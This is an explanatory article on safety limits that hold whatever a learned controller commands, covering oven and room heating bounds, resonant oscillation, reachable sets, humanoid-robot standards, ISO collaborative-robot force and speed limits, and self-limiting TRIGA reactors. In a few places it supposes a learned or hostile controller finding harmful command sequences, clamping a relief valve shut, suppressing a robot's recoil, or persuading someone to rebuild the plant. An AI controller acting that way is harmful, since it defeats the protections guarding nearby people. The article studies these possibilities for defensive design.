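# Safety limits that hold whatever a learned controller does

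## What it means for a safety limit not to depend on the controller

A controller-independent safety limit is a bound on what a machine, process or computer system can do, whatever commands its controller sends. The bound comes from the system being controlled, through the physics of its materials, the size of its motors or heaters, or a cap on the energy it can draw. In some research reactors, for instance, the fuel becomes less reactive as it heats, which reduces a power surge before any operator or computer responds. These limits matter for artificial intelligence because trained neural networks and language-model agents now send many of the commands, and it is hard to determine in advance what those commands will be.

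### The parts of a control loop

A kitchen oven is a simple example of a control system. The oven is the plant, which is control engineers' term for the system they want to steer. An actuator (the heater) acts on the plant, a sensor (a thermometer) measures it, and a controller turns the sensor's readings into commands for the actuator. *ECE 486 Control Systems*, an introductory course at the University of Illinois, defines the terms this way. The parts form a feedback loop because each command changes the temperature, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a Pearson textbook chapter, counts the actuator as part of the plant. That convention suits a discussion of safety limits, because the heater's maximum power limits how hot the oven can get regardless of who or what is operating it.

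The state of a plant is the set of quantities that, together with the commands to come, fix what it does next. In a simple model an oven has one, its temperature; a moving robot has at least a position and a velocity. The safe set is the collection of states that count as safe. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, draws the line for an oven at 400°F, to protect its internal components, and models the heating with Newton's law of cooling. With slightly different letters:

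dT/dt = −k (T − R − u(M − R))

T is the oven's temperature, R is the temperature it settles at with the heater off, M is the temperature it settles at with the heater fully on, and k is a positive constant for how quickly it approaches either one. The command u runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). A thermostat sets u by a fixed rule, while a learned controller uses a rule produced by training, usually a neural network with hundreds to billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

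### Why not simply check the network

If a network chooses u, the direct way to show that the oven stays below 400°F is to prove that the network never sets the heat high when the oven is already hot. Researchers do prove such properties, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the exact problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, meaning that no known method stays fast on every instance as the instances grow. One test set in an annual verification contest shows why. Its designer encoded random logic puzzles as small networks, so a tool can settle the question about each network only by solving its puzzle.

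The tools have nonetheless become good. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the leading entry settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Most of these are local questions, though, such as whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel shifts by at most 1/255. The largest network in the contest, with 138 million weights, is one of these image classifiers. One set of problems covers a plant's entire state space, but its networks have roughly 1,000 to 4,000 weights and its plants have two to six state variables. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. A proof also covers only one set of weights, so further training requires a new proof.

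The alternative is to leave the network out of the calculation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) distinguishes two sets of states: those from which some allowed command leads to a target region, and those from which a particular network's command leads there. If the target is the unsafe region, no allowed command can lead there in one step from a state outside the first set. Computing that set takes only a model of the plant and the range of allowed commands, so the method works for a black-box controller or one that nobody has designed yet. The resulting limit can be stricter than necessary, because it guards against commands that the actual network might never send.

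### Every controller, or some controller

The exact definition follows from this. Let the plant move from state x to state F(x, u) when it receives command u, let U be the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and let S be the safe set. A controller-independent limit holds from a starting state if, for *every* sequence of commands drawn from U, the state stays in S at every later step. If the condition

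for all x in S and all u in U, F(x, u) is in S

is true, the limit holds from every starting state in S, because each step begins where the last one safely ended. Often it is true only of some smaller region inside S, and then the guarantee starts there. Where outside disturbances matter, the condition must hold for all of those too.

A safety limit that holds for every sequence of commands holds for every controller. A controller may have a memory, act at random or be malicious, but it still acts on the plant through a sequence of commands. The exception is a controller that can affect the plant other than through its actuators, for example by persuading someone to rebuild the plant.

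The oven meets the condition if its heater is weak enough. At T = M the equation gives dT/dt = −k(1 − u)(M − R), which is zero or negative for every u between 0 and 1, so an oven that starts below M never gets hotter than M. If M is 380°F, the 400°F limit holds for every controller.

Much of the control literature proves that some controller can keep the system safe, which is weaker than proving that every controller will. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses "safe set" for a region where every state has an allowed command that keeps the robot inside. Its example is a robot heading for a wall at speed v with maximum braking a. The robot needs at least v²/(2a) of clear floor to stop, so at 2 metres per second and braking of 1 metre per second squared it needs 2 metres. With that much room, a competent controller can always stop, but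 a bad one can still hit the wall. If the motor can drive the robot forward from anywhere, no starting position is safe for every controller.

Mathematicians distinguish between viable and invariant regions. In *Viability, Invariance and Reachability for Controlled Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Goreac, 2010), a region is viable if some control can keep the state inside it, and invariant if the state stays inside under every control. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) treats public-health restrictions as the control and sets a ceiling of 2% of the population infected at once, to protect intensive care. In one simulated scenario, where 85% of people are still susceptible, the strictest restrictions can keep infections under the ceiling from any starting point up to about 1.4% infected. Without restrictions, infections exceed the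 ceiling from any starting point above zero, so no starting point with any infection is safe under every control.

Two more guarantees lie between "every controller" and "some controller". An oven in a 70°F kitchen illustrates all four, this time with a strong heater (M = 550°F) and k = 0.1 per minute.

- The limit holds for every controller. With this heater it fails, since at full power the oven passes 400°F in just under 12 minutes. With the 380°F heater it holds.
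- The limit holds for every controller of a certain design. Suppose the network's last step multiplies an output between 0 and 1 by 0.68. Whatever training does to the weights, u never exceeds 0.68 and the oven settles no higher than about 396°F. Anyone who swaps in a different program loses the guarantee.
- The limit holds for any controller behind a safety filter, a second device that overrides bad commands. A cut-out that turns the heater off at 390°F would do, provided it is quick. At full power this oven climbs from 390°F to 400°F in about 39 seconds, so a cut-out that looks at the thermometer once a minute can be too late.
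- Some controller keeps the plant within the limit. Leaving the heater off does that. What the installed controller does is left open.

All four also depend on facts about the world. At a steady temperature, an oven loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, and the loss is proportional to the gap between the oven's temperature and the kitchen's. If a blanket halved the 380°F oven's heat loss at any given gap, the same heater would raise it twice as far above the kitchen's temperature, to 690°F. The cut-out can fail in a different way, if its thermometer isn't measuring the oven's temperature. Pearson's chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. A filter that relied on that thermometer would have let every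 command through.

### Inherent, passive, fail-safe, foolproof

Nuclear engineers had to sort out related terms after designers of new reactors began using words like "inherent" and "passive" in conflicting senses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathered specialists in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988, which led to its *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The drafters required that no definition allow anyone to describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

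The IAEA defines an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design concept. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong in it. No internal or external change may bring the hazard back, and the term applies only to the hazard named. A power reactor holds radioactive fission products that keep giving off heat, excess reactivity that could drive a power surge, and energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. Eliminating all of these hazards appears impossible at practical sizes, so the IAEA advises against calling any whole power plant or its reactor "inherently safe". The 380°F oven would fail the test even for overheating alone, because a blanket could still make it overheat. A controller-independent limit is more modest, since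 it deals only with hazards that arrive through commands and may rest on stated assumptions about the plant and its surroundings.

A passive component needs no outside power, signal or force to operate. It relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and energy already stored inside it. It can still break, and a person can deliberately defeat it, so the IAEA insists that passive safety is not the same as inherent safety or absolute reliability. The IAEA sorts passive components into four categories by how self-contained they are, not by how well they work. Category A, the most self-contained, has no moving parts or moving fluid (the metal cladding around nuclear fuel). Category B allows moving fluid (cooling by natural circulation), and category C allows moving mechanical parts (a relief valve). Category D allows an outside signal to start a process that then runs passively, as when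 trip logic releases control rods that fall under gravity.

A component is fail-safe *with respect to a given failure* if that failure leads directly to a safe condition, without relying on a backup system to switch on. For example, a heater relay that springs open when it loses power is fail-safe against a power cut, but not against its contacts welding shut.

"Foolproof" means safe against human error or misguided human action. The IAEA's explanation narrows this to actions that are faulty but well-intentioned. That is a serious restriction for a learned controller, because training can produce a controller that raises its score through commands no sensible operator would try, and an attacker may take over a controller that was behaving well. A controller-independent limit covers both cases because it holds for every command, including hostile ones. It does not cover tampering with the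 protective device itself. For example, a robot arm that can reach a relief valve could clamp it shut, which is the kind of wilful interference the IAEA warned about.

### From chemical plants to machine learning

The IAEA's drafters took their idea of inherent safety largely from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In 1974 a plant at Flixborough in England leaked hot, pressurised cyclohexane, and the vapour cloud exploded. Kletz responded with a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which AIChE (2012) places at the start of inherently safer design. His *Inherently Safer Plants* sets out the main methods: use less of the dangerous material, use a safer one, use it in a less hazardous form, or eliminate the hazardous equipment or operation. He too separates passive from inherent safety. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anyone switching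 it on, but it is not inherently safe because it can fall off or a maintenance crew can forget to put it back.

One of Kletz's examples is a limit that does not depend on the controller, though he called it inherently safe control. A waterworks can adjust the pH of drinking water with sulphuric acid, but a faulty dosing system can then add too much. If it uses carbon dioxide instead, the excess does not dissolve, so the water cannot be overdosed however far the controller opens the valve.

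He usually called such designs inherently *safer* rather than inherently safe, and he warned that they did not guarantee complete safety. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) follows the chemical industry in counting a hazard as inherently managed if the design reduces it to a tolerable size, while the IAEA requires the design to eliminate it.

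Philosophers of engineering then generalised the idea. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) opens with the question "safe against what?" and lists four widely used principles: inherently safe design, safety factors, negative feedback and multiple independent barriers. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. It does not give negative feedback its own category, which is a small loss here because building a plant that counteracts its controller is one of the main ways to get a limit that holds for every command.

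*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies the four categories to trained models. Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities of harm are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. His example of inherently safe design is an airship that contains no hydrogen. In machine learning, he worries that a complex model will exploit a quirk in the training data that disappears in use. To exclude this hazard, he insists on models that people can interpret and drops input features that do not cause the outcome. He interprets safety reserves as training against the worst case, and safe fail as a model declining to answer and handing the case to a person.

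Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, extended the scheme to surgical robots and self-driving cars. They added that explaining an opaque model after the fact does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. They also noted that handing over to a person takes time. In a system that works in milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch is fast enough.

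In machine learning, "inherently safe" came to describe the model, whereas a controller-independent limit is a property of the plant. Interpretability makes a bad command less likely, but it doesn't bound the command's effect as the limit does. A three-line rule that anyone can read will still overheat the 550°F oven if the rule is wrong, while even a network that nobody understands cannot heat the 380°F oven past its limit.

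The difference also affects how to read pessimistic verdicts. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adopted Varshney's categories, judged the field far from inherently safe AI, and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins instead. That judgement was about the models that drive the vehicle. If a vehicle's motor is too weak to push it past 25 kilometres per hour on level ground, that limit holds whichever model is driving, though the vehicle could go faster downhill.

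## Limiting how hard a controller can push

A weak enough heater cannot overheat an oven, whatever the controller does. Engineers work out how weak it must be by comparing the most heat it can supply with the heat that escapes. The same kind of comparison works for many plants that settle on their own and have actuators of limited strength.

A heated room is the simplest case. If a learned controller chooses the heater's power P, the room's temperature T follows the same law of cooling as the oven's, written here in watts:

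C dT/dt = P − h(T − Ta)

C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, Ta is the outside temperature, and h is the rate at which heat escapes per degree of difference between inside and outside. Suppose the heater can supply at most 1,500 watts, h is 50 watts per degree, and Ta is 20 °C. At 50 °C the room is 30 degrees warmer than the outside and loses 50 × 30 = 1,500 watts, as much as the heater can supply. A room that starts below 50 °C therefore never gets hotter than that, whatever the controller commands.

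In general the limit is Ta + Pmax/h, where Pmax is the heater's maximum power. The limit doesn't depend on C, so heavy furniture changes how long the room takes to warm up but not how hot it can get. The limit exists only if the heater has a maximum power and the room loses heat. A heater with no maximum could bring the room to any temperature, and so, eventually, could a one-watt heater in a perfectly insulated room (h = 0).

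The limit rises if h falls, as it did for the oven under a blanket. If something blocks a vent and halves h to 25 watts per degree, the limit becomes 20 + 1,500/25 = 80 °C. The room warms slowly, however. With C at 360,000 joules per degree, a room that was at 50 °C when the vent closed needs about 1.6 hours at full power to reach 60 °C. A hot day also raises the limit: at 35 °C outside, it is 65 °C with the vent open and 95 °C with it blocked. A careful designer calculates the limit from the lowest h and the highest Ta that could plausibly occur, and makes sure that nobody can plug in a second heater. If the controller also operates the vent, it can lower h itself, so the limit must be calculated with the vent closed, which gives 80 °C when it is 20 °C outside.

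Unlike reactor fuel that becomes less reactive as it heats, this heater can keep supplying full power however hot the room is.

### The worst command is seldom a steady one

It is easy to find the heater's worst command, which is full power for ever. Extra heat now never makes the room cooler later, so an engineer can measure the limit by turning the heater up and waiting. That test is badly misleading for a plant that can vibrate, such as a flexible robot arm or a load hanging from a crane. These behave roughly like a mass on a spring:

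m x″ + c x′ + k x = F

Here x is the displacement of the mass, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The mass m, damping c and spring stiffness k are constants. The controller chooses the force F, up to a maximum in either direction. If it holds the force at the maximum, the mass comes to rest at a distance d = F/k, which is 1 centimetre for a force of 100 newtons and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre.

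The damping ratio ζ = c/(2√(km)) measures how quickly a vibration dies away. At ζ = 0.05, each swing to one side is about 85% as large as the swing before it. Call that fraction r. Now suppose the controller reverses the force every time the mass stops to turn round. If the mass has stopped at a distance A to the left and the controller pushes to the right, the mass swings about its new resting point, which is d to the right of centre. It starts A + d away from that point, so it overshoots by r(A + d) and stops at d + r(A + d) on the right. The swings grow until this equals A, which gives

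A = d (1 + r)/(1 − r) = d coth(πζ / 2√(1 − ζ²))

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. For ζ = 0.05 the factor is about 12.7, so the force that held the mass at 1 centimetre can swing it out to 12.7 centimetres.

No sequence of commands can do worse from a standing start. A push moves the mass left or right at a chosen later moment, depending on how many half-swings lie between the two, and the reversing controller always pushes in the direction that adds to the displacement at that moment. So 12.7 is the limit for any controller that starts from rest, though a steady push would suggest a different one.

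The swings build up quickly, from 1.9 centimetres on the first to 3.4 on the second and 6.0 on the fourth. A part that can withstand 5 centimetres, five times the steady deflection, breaks before the end of the second full oscillation. Testing with a smooth sine wave at the worst frequency is much better than testing with a steady push, but it still produces only about 10 times the steady deflection. More damping greatly reduces the largest possible swing, to 6.4 times the steady deflection at ζ = 0.1 and to the steady deflection itself at ζ = 1, where the mass no longer overshoots. With no damping, the swings can grow without limit.

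Random testing is also a poor guide to what an optimising controller will do. Suppose a tester tosses a coin before each half-swing to decide which way to push. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes, only two take the mass from rest to more than ten times its steady deflection. A controller that scores higher for more movement can find those two without searching all 1,024, because each well-timed push raises the score a little and training reinforces it. *Mountain Car*, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), relies on the same effect. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so someone who tested it only at full throttle would conclude that it could never leave the valley, but successful controllers learn to roll back up the opposite slope and take a run-up.

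A controller can also push in time with the oscillation by accident. If a delay makes its corrections arrive half an oscillation late, a force meant to slow the mass speeds it up instead.

One remedy is to limit how fast the actuator can change its force, since a controller's authority depends on speed as well as strength. Suppose the actuator needs ten full oscillations to go from a full push to a full pull. Its force then hardly changes within a single swing, and no sequence of commands can move the mass further than about 1.4 times its steady deflection, even though the maximum force is the same as before. The limit has to be in the actuator or in hardware the controller cannot bypass, because a smoothing step in the controller's own code limits only the controllers that include it.

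### Everything the controller can reach

For plants with more parts, engineers try to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state that some allowed sequence of commands can produce from a given start. If the whole reachable set lies inside the safe set, the limit holds for every controller. For the mass on a spring, the reachable set is a region in a plot of velocity against position that extends 12.7 d to either side of the centre.

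Calculating the reachable set exactly is rarely practical beyond a few state variables, so most methods enclose it in a simpler, larger shape. If the larger shape fits inside the safe set, so does the reachable set. Simulation can underestimate the reachable set, because a thousand runs give only a thousand points inside it and may miss the dangerous states. For a linear plant (one whose response doubles when the command doubles), the extreme states come from commands that switch between full force one way and full force the other, so a computer can find the edge of the reachable set in any chosen direction with a single calculation.

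Another method doesn't follow the plant through time at all. It looks for a region whose boundary no command can cross. In the heated room, that region is every temperature up to 50 °C. In general, let V be a function of the state and let the region be all states where V is at most some number b. The region is invariant if, everywhere on its boundary,

for *every* u in U, V does not increase.

A region is viable if, from every state in it, some sequence of allowed control inputs keeps the system inside. The largest viable region within the safe set is called the viability kernel. If the system starts outside the kernel, even a perfect controller can't keep it in the safe set indefinitely.

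Control theorists have a name for plants whose response to limited commands stays limited. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced the idea of input-to-state stability in 1989. A plant has this property if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u| so far)

The β term is the effect of the starting state, which shrinks to zero over time. The γ term depends only on how large the commands have been. For the heated room, x is the number of degrees above the outside temperature, β shrinks exponentially and γ is P/h. The inequality also covers outside disturbances if u includes them along with the commands.

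Every stable linear plant is input-to-state stable, but nonlinear plants can be stable at rest and still run away under a limited command. Consider

dx/dt = −x + ux

With u = 0, x shrinks towards zero. If u never exceeds 0.5, x still shrinks, but more slowly. If u can reach 2, x can grow without limit. The command here changes the plant's tendency to settle, much as a controller does when it can shut a vent. So someone has to show that the plant stays stable for all commands up to the actuators' maximum. Checking that the plant is stable when left alone and that its actuators have a maximum is not enough.

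### Machines that fall over when the power goes off

A balanced pole does not settle by itself. Picture a weight on top of a light rod 1 metre long, with a motorised hinge at the bottom. Once the rod leans by an angle θ, gravity pulls it further over:

θ″ = (g/L) sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the rod. For small angles the solution from rest is θ(t) = θ(0) cosh(t√(g/L)). A rod that starts 1° off vertical reaches 10° in 0.96 seconds if the motor does nothing, and is horizontal after about 1.7 seconds.

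"Do nothing" is one of the commands that a controller can send, so no controller-independent limit can keep this pole upright. A weaker motor makes matters worse. Suppose the motor can just hold the rod at a 5° lean. Close to vertical, a good controller can recover the rod only if

|θ + θ′/√(g/L)| < 5°

This band is the viability kernel. A rod leaning 2° is inside it when standing still, but outside it when falling at 10° per second, because the left-hand side then comes to 5.2° and no controller can stop it from falling. Doubling the motor's strength doubles the width of the band, but it also lets a bad controller throw the rod over harder. Limiting the motor's strength for safety therefore also narrows the range of states from which a controller can keep the rod balanced.

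A standing humanoid robot has the same problem. Its centre of mass may be about a metre above its ankles, so it topples roughly as fast as the pole, or faster if its knees fold when the motors lose power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for such industrial robots. The draft covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including those with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels.

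Cutting the power, the usual last resort, can make a humanoid robot fall. When an emergency stop cuts the power to an arm on a workbench, brakes can hold the arm in place, but brakes on a humanoid's joints keep it upright only if its weight happens to be over its feet at that moment. The robot could kneel before switching off, but it would need power, balance sensors and a working controller for another second or two. Safety would then depend on a backup controller, with all its software in the trusted base. The alternative is to change the robot's hardware, for example by putting its upper body on a heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power.

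According to ISO's original proposal for the standard, existing standards did not fit because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. ISO had a working draft in June 2025. The project has since reached the committee-draft stage, when the responsible committee reviews the text, and national standards bodies still have to vote on it before publication. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would end in 2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* dates the start of a parallel European project to January 2026.

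Even when finished, Part 1 will cover only the robots themselves, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Part 2 will cover how companies integrate them into a particular job. Robots in homes and shops come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, and its revision is in the approval phase.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoid robots to start working without fences within 18 months of October 2026 and judged the safety standards nowhere near ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology. The first international standard for legged robots came out in 2026, but it deals with performance. According to 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, it sets out how to test walking on stairs,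 slopes and obstacles, as well as perception and decision-making. A robot could do well on all these tests without having a safe way to switch off.

### How fast a robot may move if it might hit someone

Robot arms that share a workspace with people have had numerical limits since 2016, when ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It allows four ways of working together. A person can guide the arm by hand, the arm can stop when someone comes near, it can adjust its speed to keep its distance, or it can be gentle enough that contact does no harm. Only the last, power and force limiting, allows contact while the robot is moving by itself. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reports that this material is now part of ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for robot systems. The revision also dropped the notion of a "collaborative robot". Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain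 in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that only an application can now count as collaborative, because the same arm may be safe in one job and dangerous in another.

The limits are based on the force and pressure a human body can withstand. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reproduces the table that ISO adopted. The maximum force on a forearm that a robot has trapped against something is 160 newtons, roughly the weight of 16 kilograms. If the arm is free to recoil, the limit doubles to 320 newtons, because tissue tolerates a brief impact better than a sustained squeeze. Separate pressure limits come from a study of 100 people. Each is set at the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources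 and aim to prevent even minor injuries.

To turn a force into a speed, ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. The robot, with effective mass m_R, hits a body part of mass m_H at speed v. The spring, which represents soft tissue, compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so by then the two masses have lost ½μv² of kinetic energy, where

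μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. That energy is now in the spring, and a spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

ISO gives the human forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre. It calculates a robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the payload, which is 5.545 kilograms for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. The reduced mass of the robot and forearm is then 5.545 × 2/7.545 = 1.47 kilograms, and the permitted speed is 320/√(1.47 × 40,000) = 1.32 metres per second.

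A forearm trapped against a table cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues argue that m_H should be infinite. This makes μ equal to the robot's full effective mass and lowers the speed limit to 0.34 metres per second. ISO's method lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but still uses the forearm's 2-kilogram mass in the formula, which gives a speed limit of 0.66 metres per second. At that speed, the model predicts about 311 newtons on a trapped arm, nearly twice the 160-newton limit.

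The formula also doesn't account for motors that keep pushing after contact, as they may under an untrusted controller. If they push with a constant force P on a trapped body part, the same spring model gives a peak force of P + √(P² + m_R k v²). A push of 50 newtons would raise the peak at 0.34 metres per second from 160 to about 218 newtons. To keep the peak at 160 newtons, the robot would have to slow to 0.21 metres per second. Limiting the speed is therefore not enough without also limiting the motors' force.

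The table shows several cases for the same forearm and robot arm. The last two rows are for an edge with an assumed contact area of 0.2 square centimetres. They are based on the pressure limit for forearm muscle, which is 180 newtons per square centimetre, or double that if the forearm is free to move.

| Contact with the forearm | Permitted force | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil, blunt surface | 320 N | 1.32 m/s |
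| Free to recoil, robot carrying 10 kg | 320 N | 1.20 m/s |
| Trapped, blunt surface | 160 N | 0.34 m/s |
| Trapped, motors still pushing with 50 N | 160 N | 0.21 m/s |
| Trapped, robot carrying 10 kg | 160 N | 0.20 m/s |
| Free to recoil, narrow edge | 72 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Trapped, narrow edge | 36 N | 0.08 m/s |

The extra 10 kilograms makes little difference to a free forearm, because a 2-kilogram arm gets knocked aside either way. It matters much more when the arm is trapped and has to absorb all of the robot's energy.

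Measurements suggest that all these speeds are best treated as estimates. For *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two robot arms down onto a force sensor 934 times, at different speeds and places. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. It was highest close to the robot's base and near the table. ISO's formula gives one speed for the whole workspace, which is 0.13 metres per second for a hand trapped under the heavier arm, a UR10e. This was slower than necessary in some places, but in others the sensor recorded much more force than the formula predicted.

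The force values are also open to revision. ISO said in 2016 that it expected them to change, and Svarny and colleagues cite a later study that found lower pain thresholds and wide variation between people. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, has since calculated new limits for all 29 body locations in ISO's table, using impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people.

### Which controllers the robot limits cover

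A speed limit of 0.34 metres per second protects someone only if the robot cannot exceed it. Most industrial arms can move faster, so they rely on safety functions that monitor speed, force and position and stop the arm when it exceeds a limit. In this respect they are like any controller behind a safety filter. DGUV requires the safety functions to meet PL d, a fairly demanding level of reliability on a scale from a to e. It makes an exception for miniature robots whose design makes them inherently safe. On most robots, anyone with the right access can raise the limits.

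DGUV's rule for measuring contact forces suits learned controllers well because the result does not depend on the ordinary control program behaving well. The tester may not rely on a limit on speed or force unless that limit is a safety function. If the ordinary program keeps the robot slow, the tester must switch that restriction off or assume the highest speed the robot could reach.

In Svarny's tests, the UR10e's built-in controller made the arm bounce back when it hit the sensor, so it never trapped anything. If the looser limit for brief impacts applies, 0.36 metres per second is acceptable at a favourable spot in the workspace, almost three times the formula's 0.13. The extra speed is safe only while the arm reacts this way, so if a learned controller could suppress the bounce, the lower limit would apply again.

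The 2025 standards also include a class for robots that are too weak to do much damage. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the new division into Class I and Class II robots among the main changes to ISO 10218-1, together with a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, the class depends on the robot's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. IBF Solutions describes Class I as very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and whose control systems usually need only PL b. The builder of such a robot therefore has less to prove about its software. If motor strength, mass and gearing alone keep a robot within its class, its limit holds for every controller.

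### Sharp tools, hot loads and other ways to do harm

The permitted force depends on the area of contact with the skin. DGUV (2019) plots force against area as a line that starts at zero, with a slope equal to the permitted pressure. A smaller contact area therefore means a smaller permitted force, so a speed that was safe with one tool can be unsafe with another. Fraunhofer IFF describes the force values as meant for blunt contacts and the pressure values for semi-sharp ones, so neither applies to a blade.

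DGUV wants the layout of the workplace to rule out contact with the head, and says that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. A robot that cannot tell which part of a person it might hit would have to assume it could hit the face, where the force limit is 65 newtons. For the Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate that this limits speed to about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the head could be trapped. That is less than a tenth of the speed they consider safe for most other parts of the body.

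People can also add energy to a collision. The v in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person, so someone who swings a forearm into a stationary robot at 1.5 metres per second exceeds the 1.32 limit. Zanella and colleagues also point out that long contact, such as spending a shift carrying loads together with a robot, may cause strain that no collision test would detect.

A humanoid's largest source of energy may be its own height. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 1 metre releases about 590 joules, which is about 460 times the 1.28 joules that the forearm in the example may absorb in a brief impact. Only part of a falling robot's energy would go into any one person, but the gap is large, and limits on the motors do not reduce it. Energy tanks, which track in software how much energy a controller may use, would not help either once the robot has started to fall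 with its power off.

Force and speed limits do not cover every hazard from what a robot carries. A mug of boiling water can scald someone at a speed well within every limit in the table. ISO (2025) leaves molten metals, acids and radiating materials out of the scope of ISO 10218-2, and the draft for self-balancing robots has a similar exclusion. A force limit also does not cover energy that the robot releases but does not supply. An arm that can push with no more than 20 newtons is unlikely to bruise anyone, but that may be enough force to open a gas tap.

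## Reactors that limit their own power

Wiring and supply limit a heater's power, but a nuclear reactor has no such limit. Its core holds enough fuel for years, and its power depends on how fast a chain reaction uses that fuel. In some designs, the chain reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, which can end a surge within a fraction of a second. No controller can switch this feedback off, because it is a property of the fuel itself. However, a controller may still be able to strengthen the chain reaction more than the feedback can weaken it.

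### Reactivity, measured in dollars

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split, or fission, releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. When k = 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. Power rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Controllers change k mainly by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, so pulling a rod out raises k. Engineers usually work with the reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is zero in a critical reactor.

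If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, nobody could control a reactor. In a small water-cooled reactor, a neutron might last 40 microseconds before causing the next fission, so there would be 25,000 generations a second. If each generation had 0.1% more neutrons than the last (k = 1.001), power would grow about 70 billion times in one second.

What makes control possible is that a small fraction of the neutrons, β, arrive late. They come from fission fragments that decay seconds or even a minute later. In the research reactor discussed below, β is 0.0075, or three neutrons in every 400. The number of neutrons n then changes according to

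dn/dt = n(ρ − β)/Λ + (delayed neutrons)

where Λ is the time between generations. While ρ is smaller than β, the first term is negative. The prompt neutrons, those released immediately, cannot keep the reaction going by themselves, so power can grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrive. Once ρ exceeds β, the reactor is prompt critical. The delayed neutrons no longer hold it back, and power grows exponentially on the timescale of Λ.

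Because this threshold matters so much, engineers call a reactivity equal to β one dollar, and a hundredth of that one cent. A critical reactor that gains 10 cents takes a little over a minute to double its power, which leaves an operator time to react. At $2.03, the power would double every 3.6 milliseconds. A control rod takes most of a second to fall into the core under gravity, so the surge would be over long before the rod was in place.

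### A pulse that ends itself

The TRIGA, a research reactor made by the American company General Atomics, can survive going prompt critical, and its operators deliberately make it do so to produce short bursts of neutrons. *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors* (Simnad, Foushee and West, 1976) reports that the designers originally wanted a fuel whose rising temperature would end a power surge before it did any damage, even if someone suddenly inserted all the excess reactivity available in the core.

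TRIGA reactors use fuel that mixes uranium with zirconium hydride. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, and hydrogen is good at slowing neutrons down. Most water-cooled reactors rely on the hydrogen in the surrounding water, but in a TRIGA much of the hydrogen is inside the fuel. When the fuel heats up, the hydrogen atoms vibrate more energetically and speed up some of the passing neutrons, so fewer of them cause fission. The effect is prompt because the heat doesn't have to leave the fuel first. An IAEA training page describes the effect as independent of any external controls.

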